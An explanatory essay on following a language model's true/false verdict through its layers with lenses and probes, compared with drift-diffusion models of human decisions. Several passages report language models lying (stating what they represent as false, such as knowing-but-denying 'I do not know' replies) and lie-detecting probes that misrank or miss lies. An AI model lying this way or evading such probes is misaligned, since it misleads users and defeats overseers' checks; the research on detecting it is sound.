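# Truth verdicts across transformer layers as evidence accumulation, and what they show about lies and beliefs

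## What does it mean to follow a model's truth verdict from layer to layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. When a user asks whether a statement is true, the model computes the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, and the likelier word usually becomes the answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of similar processing stages called layers, often several dozen of them. Researchers can record the network's internal numbers after any layer and estimate from them which answer it favours at that point. Put in order from the first layer to the last, these estimates show how a verdict forms. Psychologists have long modelled human choice as evidence that builds up over time, and their models might also describe how these estimates change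 across layers. AI safety researchers want to use the estimates to learn when a model's answer differs from what the model has worked out internally.

### One claim on its way through the network

Take the prompt "The city of Agadir is in Morocco. True or false?" Agadir is a port on Morocco's Atlantic coast, so the correct answer is "True". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries. From then on every token position has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ as

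h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the vector that arrives from the layer below, and h′_ℓ is that vector after the attention term is added. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately and often supplies facts that the model stored during training. With the Agadir claim, attention might carry information about the city forward to the position of "Morocco", and an MLP might add the country that the model associates with the city. Experiments are needed to determine how a particular model divides this work.

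The vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. If one traces the equation back to the bottom of the stack, the residual stream after layer ℓ turns out to be a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} [Attn_k(h_{k−1}) + MLP_k(h′_k)]

The vector after layer ℓ is the original token vector h_0 plus the vectors that layers 1 to ℓ have added. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply along the way. A later layer cannot delete what an earlier layer added, but it can add a vector that cancels it.

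Each position in the text can also draw only on itself and earlier positions, so at the word "Agadir" the network has no claim to judge yet. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the parallel example of "The city of Riga is in", which has no truth value until "Latvia" completes it. A verdict can therefore exist only from the country name onwards, and the natural place to look for it is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Following the verdict from layer to layer means reading that same position at each successive layer.

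After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a truth question only two of them matter much. The log-odds of "true" over "false" is the verdict margin:

margin = log p("True") − log p("False")

The margin is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", so a positive margin favours "True". If the scores are 14.2 and 11.9, the margin is 2.3, which puts the odds at about ten to one for "True". The model's final output is the answer it gives after its last layer.

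Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad examined sixteen open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters each, and most have 28 or 32 layers. Every prompt goes through all of a model's layers, however easy the question.

### Reading the answer early

A researcher can apply the final scoring step to the residual stream after layer 14 rather than after layer 32. Barez and colleagues describe the result as "what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer". Methods of this kind are called lenses. A lens is one kind of readout, which is any method that turns the residual stream at one layer into a verdict. The answer a readout gives at one layer is the layerwise verdict.

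In an invented example, a model has 32 layers, and its margin for the Agadir claim stays near zero up to layer 10, drops to −0.8 at layer 14, turns positive at layer 18 and rises to 2.3 at the last layer. The layerwise verdict at layer 14 is "false", although the final output is "True". Layer 18 is the decision layer, the first layer from which the margin keeps the same sign to the end.

A researcher obtained the "false" at layer 14 by feeding a half-processed vector to a step that training had fitted to finished ones. The model never gave that answer itself. Barez and colleagues warn that intermediate layers may organise their information quite differently from the last layer, so the "false" should be read cautiously.

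The other common readout is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's set about cities, for example, has 1,392 true and 1,358 false affirmative statements, plus negated ones. The researcher runs the statements through the model, saves the residual stream h at a chosen layer and position, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. This does not change the model. If the probe then correctly classifies statements it was not trained on, the activations at that layer carry information that correlates with truth.

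The usual measure of how well a probe separates true claims from false ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained it, for medical images, as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If a probe gives three true claims the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true claim scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) fitted a separate truth readout at every layer, using 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. The AUROC at each model's best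 layer was between 0.977 and 0.990, and separation improved with depth.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks lies and honest answers in the wrong order. In *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a standard lie-detecting probe at layer 20 of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 had an AUROC of 0.12 on one set of lies, so it gave the honest answer a higher lie score than the lie in 88% of pairs. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss lies at a strict cut-off, because AUROC measures only ranking. At the middle layer, a similar probe ranked the same lies well but caught none of them at a cut-off strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

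Later layers may never use the information that even an accurate probe finds. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover" from earlier processing. The probe's labels also come from people, so they may not match what the model represents. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it has nothing to represent about the claim either way. A probe with only two outputs will still classify the claim as true or false.

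### Why depth looks like time

People take longer to answer some questions than others, and psychologists use the delay to infer how they reach an answer. In the drift-diffusion model, the best known account, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take longer over a hard question, but its answer can settle at an earlier or later layer. The analogy with drift-diffusion is tempting because the residual stream is also a running sum.

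Some evidence supports it. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tracked the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one at each layer in 18 language models. The models generally settled on the correct answer at a later layer when the question had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. One mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, on average favoured the tempting city in its middle layers before it switched to the real capital. Measures of how the log-odds changed across layers also improved predictions of human data, including response times, beyond what the last layer provided.

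The closest numerical match between layer depth and human processing time comes from vision. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared people with a 24-layer transformer on a task of picking the odd one out. The layer at which the network's correct choice became stable correlated at 0.80 with average human reaction time, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 milliseconds more. The effect is much weaker in reading. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found across eight collections of reading data that people read a word more slowly when a model resolves it in later layers, even among equally surprising words. But the improvement in prediction was small, and it varied so much between collections that its average was distinguishable from zero only when compared with a version that had the layers shuffled.

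These results show that the depth at which a network settles on an answer is related to how difficult people find the same item. They do not establish that layers accumulate evidence towards a threshold, since a rare word or an odd shape could slow a person and delay a network for unrelated reasons. None of these experiments involved a true-or-false verdict on a factual claim.

### Truth, representation, statement

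A verdict inside the network is of interest for honesty only if one keeps it apart from the facts and from the model's answer. The Agadir claim is true, and a model can stand in four relations to it:

| Is the claim true? | What the model represents | What the model says | What to call the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agadir is in Morocco | "True" | Honest and correct |
| Yes | Agadir is not in Morocco | "False" | An honest mistake |
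| Yes | Agadir is in Morocco | "False" | A lie |
| Yes | Agadir is not in Morocco | "True" | A lie that happens to be correct |

The last row follows from the traditional definition of lying, though it looks odd. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives that definition as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, and someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying. In the entry's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, but the prisoner has still lied.

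Intention is hard to establish for a language model, and researchers handle it differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes intention in its definition of lying but builds it into the test scenarios instead of checking for it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves intention out and looks only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, though it concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Both approaches require the model to make a statement that it represents as false. This definition of a lie is enough to separate the rows of the table.

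Accuracy and honesty can then be measured separately. Ren and colleagues asked models about a fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compared it with what the model said under pressure to mislead. Among 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

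If a model can say one thing and represent another, its output alone doesn't show what it knows. Al Zami and colleagues examined 190 replies from Llama-3.3 that all read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. What a model knows also affects the remedy. Writing about AI agents that act against their operators, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observes that a model that fails to see a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and goes ahead.

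Following a verdict through the layers raises three questions. The first is whether drift-diffusion and related models of human decision-making describe how the verdict forms. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to truth verdicts across layers, so the answer has to come from measurements that researchers made for other purposes. The second is whether a language model needs a different amount of evidence to call a claim true than to call it false. The third is whether an intermediate verdict or the final output better shows what the model believes when the two disagree. The third question matters most for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer.

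## How does a drift-diffusion model turn evidence into a choice?

The drift-diffusion model comes from a statistical problem of the 1940s, which was how much data an inspector should collect before accepting or rejecting a batch of goods. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) proposed stopping as soon as the data favour one answer strongly enough, a rule called the sequential probability ratio test. Psychologists later turned a continuous version of this rule into a model of how people choose.

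### Adding evidence until it suffices

Suppose a jar holds either 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, or the reverse. Someone draws one ball at a time and puts it back, and wants to know which jar it is. A red ball is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red jar. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is 0.405, so a red ball counts as 0.405 units of evidence for "mostly red" and a blue ball as −0.405. Likelihoods of independent draws multiply, so their logarithms add. After n draws y_1 to y_n the total is

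L_n = Σ_{i=1…n} log[ p(y_i | mostly red) / p(y_i | mostly blue) ]

The person answers "red" when the total crosses an upper bound and "blue" when it crosses a lower one, and otherwise draws again.

The bounds follow from the errors that the person is willing to tolerate. Let α be the probability of answering "blue" when the jar is mostly red, and β the probability of answering "red" when it is mostly blue. Every sequence of draws that ends at an upper bound B is at least e^B times as probable with the mostly red jar as with the mostly blue one. If one adds up all such sequences, the same must hold for the answer "red" as a whole. Its probability is 1 − α with the mostly red jar and β with the mostly blue one, so 1 − α ≥ e^B β. The same argument works for the lower bound, and treating both inequalities as equalities gives

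upper bound = log[(1 − α) / β]

lower bound = log[α / (1 − β)]

If both error rates are set at 5%, the bounds are plus and minus log 19, or 2.94. Each ball moves the total by 0.405, so the total crosses a bound when one colour leads by eight. It is then 3.24 from zero, and this slight overshoot lowers the true error rate to 3.8%. The test takes 37 draws on average, while a test with a fixed number of draws would need about 75 for the same error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the general result in 1948 that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true (cited in Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*).

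Prior beliefs set the sum's starting value, which is the log-odds that a person assigns to the two hypotheses before seeing any data (Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj, 2018, *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*). The running total is then the log-odds of one hypothesis over the other, so it is on the same kind of scale as a verdict margin.

### From separate draws to a continuous path

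If the draws come faster and each one carries less evidence, the jagged sum approaches a continuous random path. The drift-diffusion model describes that path with the equation

dX = v dt + s dW

X is the evidence accumulated so far. Over a short time dt, it changes by a steady amount, v dt, and a random amount, s dW, which has a mean of zero and a variance of s² dt. X starts at z, between bounds at 0 and a, and the first bound it reaches determines the choice. For a truth question, the upper bound can stand for "true" and the lower one for "false".

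The drift rate v is the average change in evidence per unit of time. A positive drift leads towards "true", and a stronger drift reflects better evidence. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) gives the example of recognising words from a list, where a word studied three times has a higher drift rate than a word studied once. The noise s explains why the same person can answer the same question differently, and at a different speed, on two occasions. The distance a between the bounds represents how cautious the person is. The starting point z is halfway between the bounds unless the person leans towards one answer in advance.

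Only the proportions between these numbers matter. Doubling v, s, a and z together doesn't change the model's predictions, so researchers fix one of them by convention, usually the noise s, and estimate the rest.

A person's response time also includes reading the question and pressing a button. The model adds a non-decision time for this, during which X does not move. Bogacz and colleagues estimated it at 0.37 seconds for one participant who judged the direction of moving dots, a large part of most of that person's response times. If the unit of time is a layer, the non-decision time would be the layers that process the words of a claim before any evidence about its truth arrives.

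### How often the choice is right, and how long it takes

Two short arguments give the model's main predictions. Let P be the probability that the path ends at the upper bound. The quantity exp(−2vX/s²) keeps the same average as X moves, because a positive drift lowers it and the noise raises it by exactly as much. At the start it equals exp(−2vz/s²). At the end it equals exp(−2va/s²) with probability P, and 1 with probability 1 − P. Equating the two averages and solving for P gives

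P = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

For the mean decision time T, note that X gains v per unit of time on average. Its average final position is a·P, since it ends either at a or at 0, so a·P = z + v·T and

T = (a·P − z) / v

Suppose one layer is the unit of time and a claim is true, with v = 0.2, s = 1, a = 4 and z = 2. Then exp(−0.8) is 0.449 and exp(−1.6) is 0.202, so P = 0.551/0.798 = 0.69. The accumulator gives the correct answer 69% of the time. The mean decision time is (4 × 0.69 − 2)/0.2, or about 3.8 layers.

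We can interpret the 69% in terms of log-odds. If false claims have a drift of −0.2, each unit of X adds 2v/s² = 0.4 to the log-likelihood ratio. The upper bound lies two units above the start, so a path that reaches it has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.8, which corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

Moving the bounds apart makes the choice more accurate but slower. In the table, v = 0.2, s = 1, and the path always starts halfway between the bounds.

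| Distance between the bounds (a) | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.0 layers |
| 4 | 69% | 3.8 layers |
| 8 | 83% | 13.3 layers |
| 12 | 92% | 25.0 layers |
| 16 | 96% | 36.9 layers |

At the bottom of the table, the last four percentage points of accuracy add about twelve layers to the mean time, which then exceeds the depth of a 32-layer transformer. The bottom row nearly matches the jar example. If a red ball counts as 1 and a blue ball as −1, the total drifts by 0.2 per draw with a noise of 0.98, and a lead of eight corresponds to bounds 16 apart.

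Better evidence, unlike more caution, makes choices both more accurate and slightly faster. If v doubles to 0.4 while a stays at 4, accuracy rises to 83% and the mean time falls to 3.3 layers. With zero drift, the path still reaches a bound, after 4 layers on average, but it ends at each answer equally often. So reaching a bound does not by itself show that the accumulator received any evidence.

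In human data, response times help to distinguish changes in evidence from changes in caution, because the two affect the distribution of times differently. Ratcliff and McKoon compare the times by which a person has given 10% and 90% of their responses. When drift falls, the 90% time typically increases about four times as much as the 10% time. When the bounds move apart, it increases only about twice as much.

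### Why errors can be slow or fast

With a single drift rate and a starting point halfway between the bounds, correct answers and errors have the same distribution of decision times. People almost never show this pattern. Their errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard and they are careful, and faster when the task is easy or they hurry.

The standard remedy is to let the parameters vary between trials, where each trial is one decision in an experiment. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with two kinds of trial that differ in drift. On high-drift trials, correct answers and errors both take 400 milliseconds, and 5% of answers are wrong. On low-drift trials, both take 600 milliseconds, and 20% are wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, most errors come from the slower trials, so errors take longer overall, averaging 560 milliseconds compared with about 491 for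 correct answers.

A varying starting point instead makes errors faster than correct answers, because a path that starts near the wrong bound is more likely to end there and gets there quickly.

Non-decision time varies too, which mainly affects the fastest responses. In *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors*, Dao, Gunawan and colleagues (2023) list seven parameters for this "full" model, which are the averages of drift, starting point and non-decision time, the spread of each, and the distance between the bounds. The noise s is not among them because researchers fix its value.

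### Accumulators that work differently

The basic model keeps one total, in which evidence for "true" is automatically evidence against "false". A race model keeps two:

dy_T = I_T dt + s dW_T

dy_F = I_F dt + s dW_F

Here I_T and I_F are the average inputs to the "true" and "false" accumulators, and the two noise terms are independent. The first total to reach its threshold decides the answer. Strengthening both inputs equally speeds up a race but doesn't affect the basic model, which depends only on the difference between them. The net evidence at the decision is always the same in the basic model but varies in a race. With thresholds of 4, the losing total might be 1 on one trial and 3.5 on another, so the net evidence would be 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Bogacz and colleagues show that the race cannot be reduced to the drift-diffusion model, so it is not the fastest procedure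 for a given accuracy.

The linear ballistic accumulator, which Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote introduced in 2008, is a race model with no noise within a trial. As Dao and colleagues describe it, each accumulator gets a random starting point and a random drift rate at the start of the trial, then rises in a straight line. Suppose the threshold is 4. A "true" accumulator that starts at 1 and gains 0.5 per layer reaches it after 6 layers, while a "false" accumulator that starts at 2.5 and gains 0.2 per layer needs 7.5 layers and loses. The starting points and rates determine the outcome from the first layer, so errors happen only when the wrong accumulator gets a better start or a higher rate. This variant matters for transformers because an ordinary pass through their layers involves no random noise.

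It is hard to tell the ballistic model from the diffusion model by response times alone, because the ballistic model's random starts and rates can also produce skewed times and slow or fast errors. The paths are more informative, since ballistic paths are straight and diffusion paths often reverse direction. Their spread also grows at different rates. Ignoring the bounds, the standard deviation of the basic diffusion model's paths grows with the square root of time, from 2 after four layers to 4 after sixteen when s = 1. In a ballistic accumulator with a fixed start and a standard deviation of 0.5 in its rate, the paths' standard deviation grows in proportion to time, from 2 to 8 over the same layers.

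Two further processes appear in the leaky competing accumulator of Marius Usher and James McClelland. Each total loses a fraction k of itself per unit of time, which is the leak, and each suppresses the other with a strength w:

dy_T = (I_T − k y_T − w y_F) dt + s dW_T

dy_F = (I_F − k y_F − w y_T) dt + s dW_F

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the average change in the difference D = y_T − y_F, which is (w − k)D + (I_T − I_F) per unit of time. If leak and suppression are equal, the first term disappears and D accumulates as in the basic model. Bogacz and colleagues add that leak and suppression must also be strong relative to the noise for the whole system to behave like a single accumulator.

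If the leak is stronger than the suppression, old evidence fades. With k larger than w by 0.1 per layer, only 37% of a piece of evidence remains after ten layers, and a constant input difference of 0.2 raises D to no more than 2 on average. If suppression is stronger by the same amount, an early lead grows to 2.7 times its size over ten layers, and later evidence is less likely to reverse it. Researchers can therefore look for a leak by shifting the same evidence earlier or later in a trial, because timing has no effect on the total in the basic model. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, describes studies in which people judged a sequence of items and gave extra weight to late items in some cases and to early items in others.

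### Bounds that fall with time

The last variant keeps the single accumulator but moves the bounds closer together over time, so the longer a decision takes, the less evidence it needs. An "urgency signal", which multiplies the evidence by a growing factor, has much the same effect.

Lowering the bounds over time makes sense when questions differ in difficulty. The proof that the sequential test is optimal assumes that the quality of the evidence is known beforehand. When the quality is unknown, a total that is still near its starting point after a long wait suggests a hard question, and *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) explains that waiting longer would gain little.

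Falling bounds make late decisions less accurate. With fixed bounds and a constant drift, a decision in the worked example has a 69% chance of being right whether it comes at layer 2 or layer 20. If the bounds have moved to within one unit of the starting point by layer 20, the chance at that layer falls to 60%. Trial-to-trial variation in drift also makes late decisions less accurate, so researchers need the full distributions of response times to tell the two explanations apart.

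Ratcliff and colleagues report one such comparison, with hundreds of participants in ten studies from three laboratories. Fixed bounds described the great majority of participants better than falling bounds or an urgency signal did. Falling bounds predicted errors that were slower, relative to correct answers, than the errors people made. Support for falling bounds came mostly from monkeys, or from people doing tasks designed for monkeys. Calder-Travis and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed and cite several studies in which bounds seem to fall.

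Researchers still fit and compare all these versions. *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that can estimate the parameters of many of them without retraining for each one. It groups models with fixed and falling bounds into one family, in which a simpler model is usually a special case of a more general one. Racing diffusions form a separate family because no simple restriction on the parameters turns one family into the other.

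### What the model explains in people

In one of Ratcliff and McKoon's experiments, fifteen students watched dots on a screen and judged whether some of them were moving left or right. As the share of dots that moved together increased from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. From the easiest condition to the hardest, the slow tail of the response times shifted by as much as 300 milliseconds and the fast edge by less than 40, which is the pattern a lower drift rate predicts.

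The model can also change how we explain the familiar finding that older adults respond more slowly than young ones. In many tasks, the fits that Ratcliff and colleagues review show that older adults set their bounds further apart and have longer non-decision times. Those fits show no decline in drift rate, so the slower responses don't imply that older adults extract poorer evidence.

A constant drift describes some decisions poorly, including some judgments about whether a sentence is true. People who are made to answer early mostly call "a bird is a robin" true, apparently because birds and robins are strongly associated. Given more time, they call it false. Ratcliff and colleagues attribute the reversal to two sources of information that become available at different times, so the drift changes during the decision. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the standard model only for single-stage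 decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and checking a factual claim may well involve more than one stage.

The basic model also fails to explain why people are often less confident after slow decisions, even when the experimenter keeps the difficulty constant. In that model, every decision for "true" ends at the same bound, so each should leave a person with the same amount of evidence and therefore the same confidence. The extended models that worked best for Calder-Travis and colleagues keep a single accumulator, but base confidence on the accumulated evidence minus a penalty for the time taken.

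### Accumulation in the brain

Neuroscientists take the model seriously largely because of recordings from monkeys. In the moving-dots task, neurons in visual area MT respond to the motion at each moment, and their activity is noisy. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps control eye movements, behave more like a running total. Howard and colleagues recount that the firing rate of LIP neurons climbs faster when more dots move together and reaches roughly the same level just before the monkey responds, however long the decision took. Doug Hanes and Jeffrey Schall had already found in 1996 that neurons in another eye-movement area, the frontal eye fields, set off a movement when their firing rate reached a particular value.

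Howard and colleagues cite later work showing that monkeys do not need LIP to make these decisions, so a signal can follow the accumulated evidence without producing the choice. Monkeys' response times also do not always fit the model. In one well-known set of dot-motion data, they were distributed almost symmetrically, whereas the model predicts a long tail of slow responses, which Ratcliff and McKoon found in people.

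Recordings from rodents suggest that neurons may also represent the total in another way. Ari Morcos and Christopher Harvey had mice run along a virtual corridor and turn towards the side that had shown more visual cues. Individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex became active one after another, each at a different point on the way to a decision, rather than ramping up as the evidence grew. Howard and colleagues propose that the ramping and sequential neurons are two mathematical encodings of the same accumulated evidence. If so, a population of neurons could represent the total even if no single cell tracks it.

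## How is a true-or-false verdict read from an intermediate layer?

Fitting an accumulation model to a transformer requires a number at each layer that can represent the evidence gathered so far. The obvious candidate is the verdict margin, which at layer ℓ is log p_ℓ("True") − log p_ℓ("False"). The model computes these probabilities only after its last layer, so at an earlier layer, such as layer 14 of 32, a researcher needs a readout to derive them from the residual stream. Different readouts can give different margins for the same vector because they rest on different assumptions about how an intermediate-layer vector relates to an answer.

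### The logit lens

The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the model's last operations early:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

W_U, the unembedding matrix, is the fixed matrix that scores every token, and it has one row of weights per token. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum, which is the same for "True" and "False" and so cancels from the margin. In models whose normalisation only divides by the typical size of the entries, as most recent ones do, this leaves

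margin_ℓ = u · h_ℓ / r_ℓ

Here u is the row for "True" minus the row for "False", adjusted for the fixed weights of the normalisation, and r_ℓ is the root mean square of the entries of h_ℓ. The logit lens therefore measures how far the residual stream extends along one fixed direction, relative to its size.

This makes sense only if that direction means the same thing at layer 14 as at the final layer. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption as setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. They use the lens anyway because they want to measure how close a vector is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, not to predict what later layers will turn it into.

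The assumption fails for some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M. Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can be biased towards some of them. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word probabilities from the lens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

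Such a bias could be mistaken for evidence accumulation. If the lens favours "False" in the middle layers whatever the claim, and the bias fades later, every margin rises with depth. This would look like positive drift from a starting point near "false", even though the claims contributed nothing to it. Belrose and colleagues object on similar grounds to treating these trajectories as changing beliefs, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction an observer can predict.

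### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, fitted separately for each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues start from the logit lens by setting A_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. They run ordinary text through the model and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Training takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each and uses no truth labels. This training greatly reduces the bias and brings the predictions closer to the final output at every depth.

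The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a drawback when the aim is to detect a model whose output contradicts what it represents internally. Suppose a model represents a claim as true at layer 18 but is instructed to lie. If the vector at that layer already contains signs of the coming "False", the tuned lens may pick them up and give "False" too.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the same tendency with ordinary facts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the logit lens showed "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b_ℓ, which is the same for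 every input. A verdict read at those depths would therefore reflect typical text more than the claim.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, based on how the later layers respond to small changes:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each entry of the Jacobian ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ, in row i and column j, measures how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per small change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. J_ℓ is the average of this matrix over a thousand text passages, over the positions in each passage, and over the current and later positions where an effect could appear. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

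Because the average includes later positions, a high score for "false" means that vectors like this one tend to make the model say "false" now or later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts this with the other two lenses, which mainly estimate the next token. A Jacobian-lens verdict can therefore differ from the next word even when the model isn't concealing anything.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept, such as Mars in the example above. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more often than the other lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Through most of the network, it was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which fits its purpose. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a small advantage for the Jacobian lens in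 an Italian model, Minerva-7B. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected 25 cases of a suppressed word and the logit lens detected 21.

The method assumes that an average response describes the particular prompt being read. But the network is not linear, so the true response varies with the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and they can name only concepts that have a single-token word. They also list active words without showing how the words belong together. If a prompt contains two claims and "false" appears near the top of the list, the lens does not show which claim it applies to.

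### Patchscopes

The lenses replace the remaining layers with one simple step. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the model finish processing the vector in a different context. For the Agadir claim, a researcher would save the residual stream at the last token after layer 14. The researcher would then run a second prompt made of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?", which encourages the model to name whatever stands at the question mark. During this run, the researcher would replace the vector at the question mark with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".

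Researchers can choose the second prompt, the position, the layer, the model and any transformation of the vector. The logit and tuned lenses are special cases in which the vector goes straight to the last layer. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt predicted the model's next token better than either lens in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters.

But Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the remaining layers in the second run may add information to the vector, although none of it can come from the original prompt. Suppose the vector at layer 14 contains "Agadir" and "Morocco" but no verdict yet. The remaining layers could compare the two and produce "True", and the researcher would place the verdict at too early a layer.

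### A trained linear probe

Researchers usually fit a probe's score, w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ, by logistic regression, so it estimates the log-odds that the claim is true. Apart from constants and normalisation, each lens's score is also a dot product of h_ℓ with a direction. The logit lens uses the direction u at every layer, the tuned lens uses A_ℓᵀu, and the Jacobian lens uses J_ℓᵀu, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. A probe instead learns its direction from labelled claims, so it can detect information about truth that is unrelated to the words "True" and "False".

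A probe can separate the claims it was trained on without having found anything related to truth. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,096 weights, while the set of affirmative city statements from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has only 2,750 claims. With more weights than claims, some direction will almost always separate the claims labeled true from those labeled false, even if the labels are random. The probe therefore has to be tested on new claims, and even high accuracy there can mislead. A probe might learn how often a city and a country appear together in text, which predicts truth on a list of cities but not on a list of popular myths. Even success on new topics would not show that later layers use the direction.

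### Why margins from different layers may not share a scale

The logit-lens margin can fall even when no layer adds evidence against the claim, because the formula divides by r_ℓ. Suppose u · h_ℓ is 6 and r_ℓ is 2 at one layer, so the margin is 3. If the next few layers add only material unrelated to the claim, u · h_ℓ stays at 6, but if r_ℓ rises to 4, the margin falls to 1.5.

The geometry of the residual stream also changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that two entries of the vector begin to vary far more than all the others at layer 4. Apart from these outliers, the statistics of the vectors change steadily from layer to layer. Probe scores also have a scale problem. If a probe separates its training claims perfectly, logistic regression can always improve the fit by making w_ℓ longer, so the size of the score depends on the penalty that the researcher sets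 for long vectors.

A drift rate computed from raw margins may therefore partly measure a change of units. The sign of a margin can also mislead. In the invented example of the Agadir claim, the margin at layer 14 was −0.8, giving a layerwise verdict of "false". Suppose that true claims average −0.6 at this layer and false claims average −2.2. The midpoint is −1.4, so −0.8 lies on the true side, and the apparent "false" comes from an offset that all claims share. Correcting the zero point also moves the decision layer.

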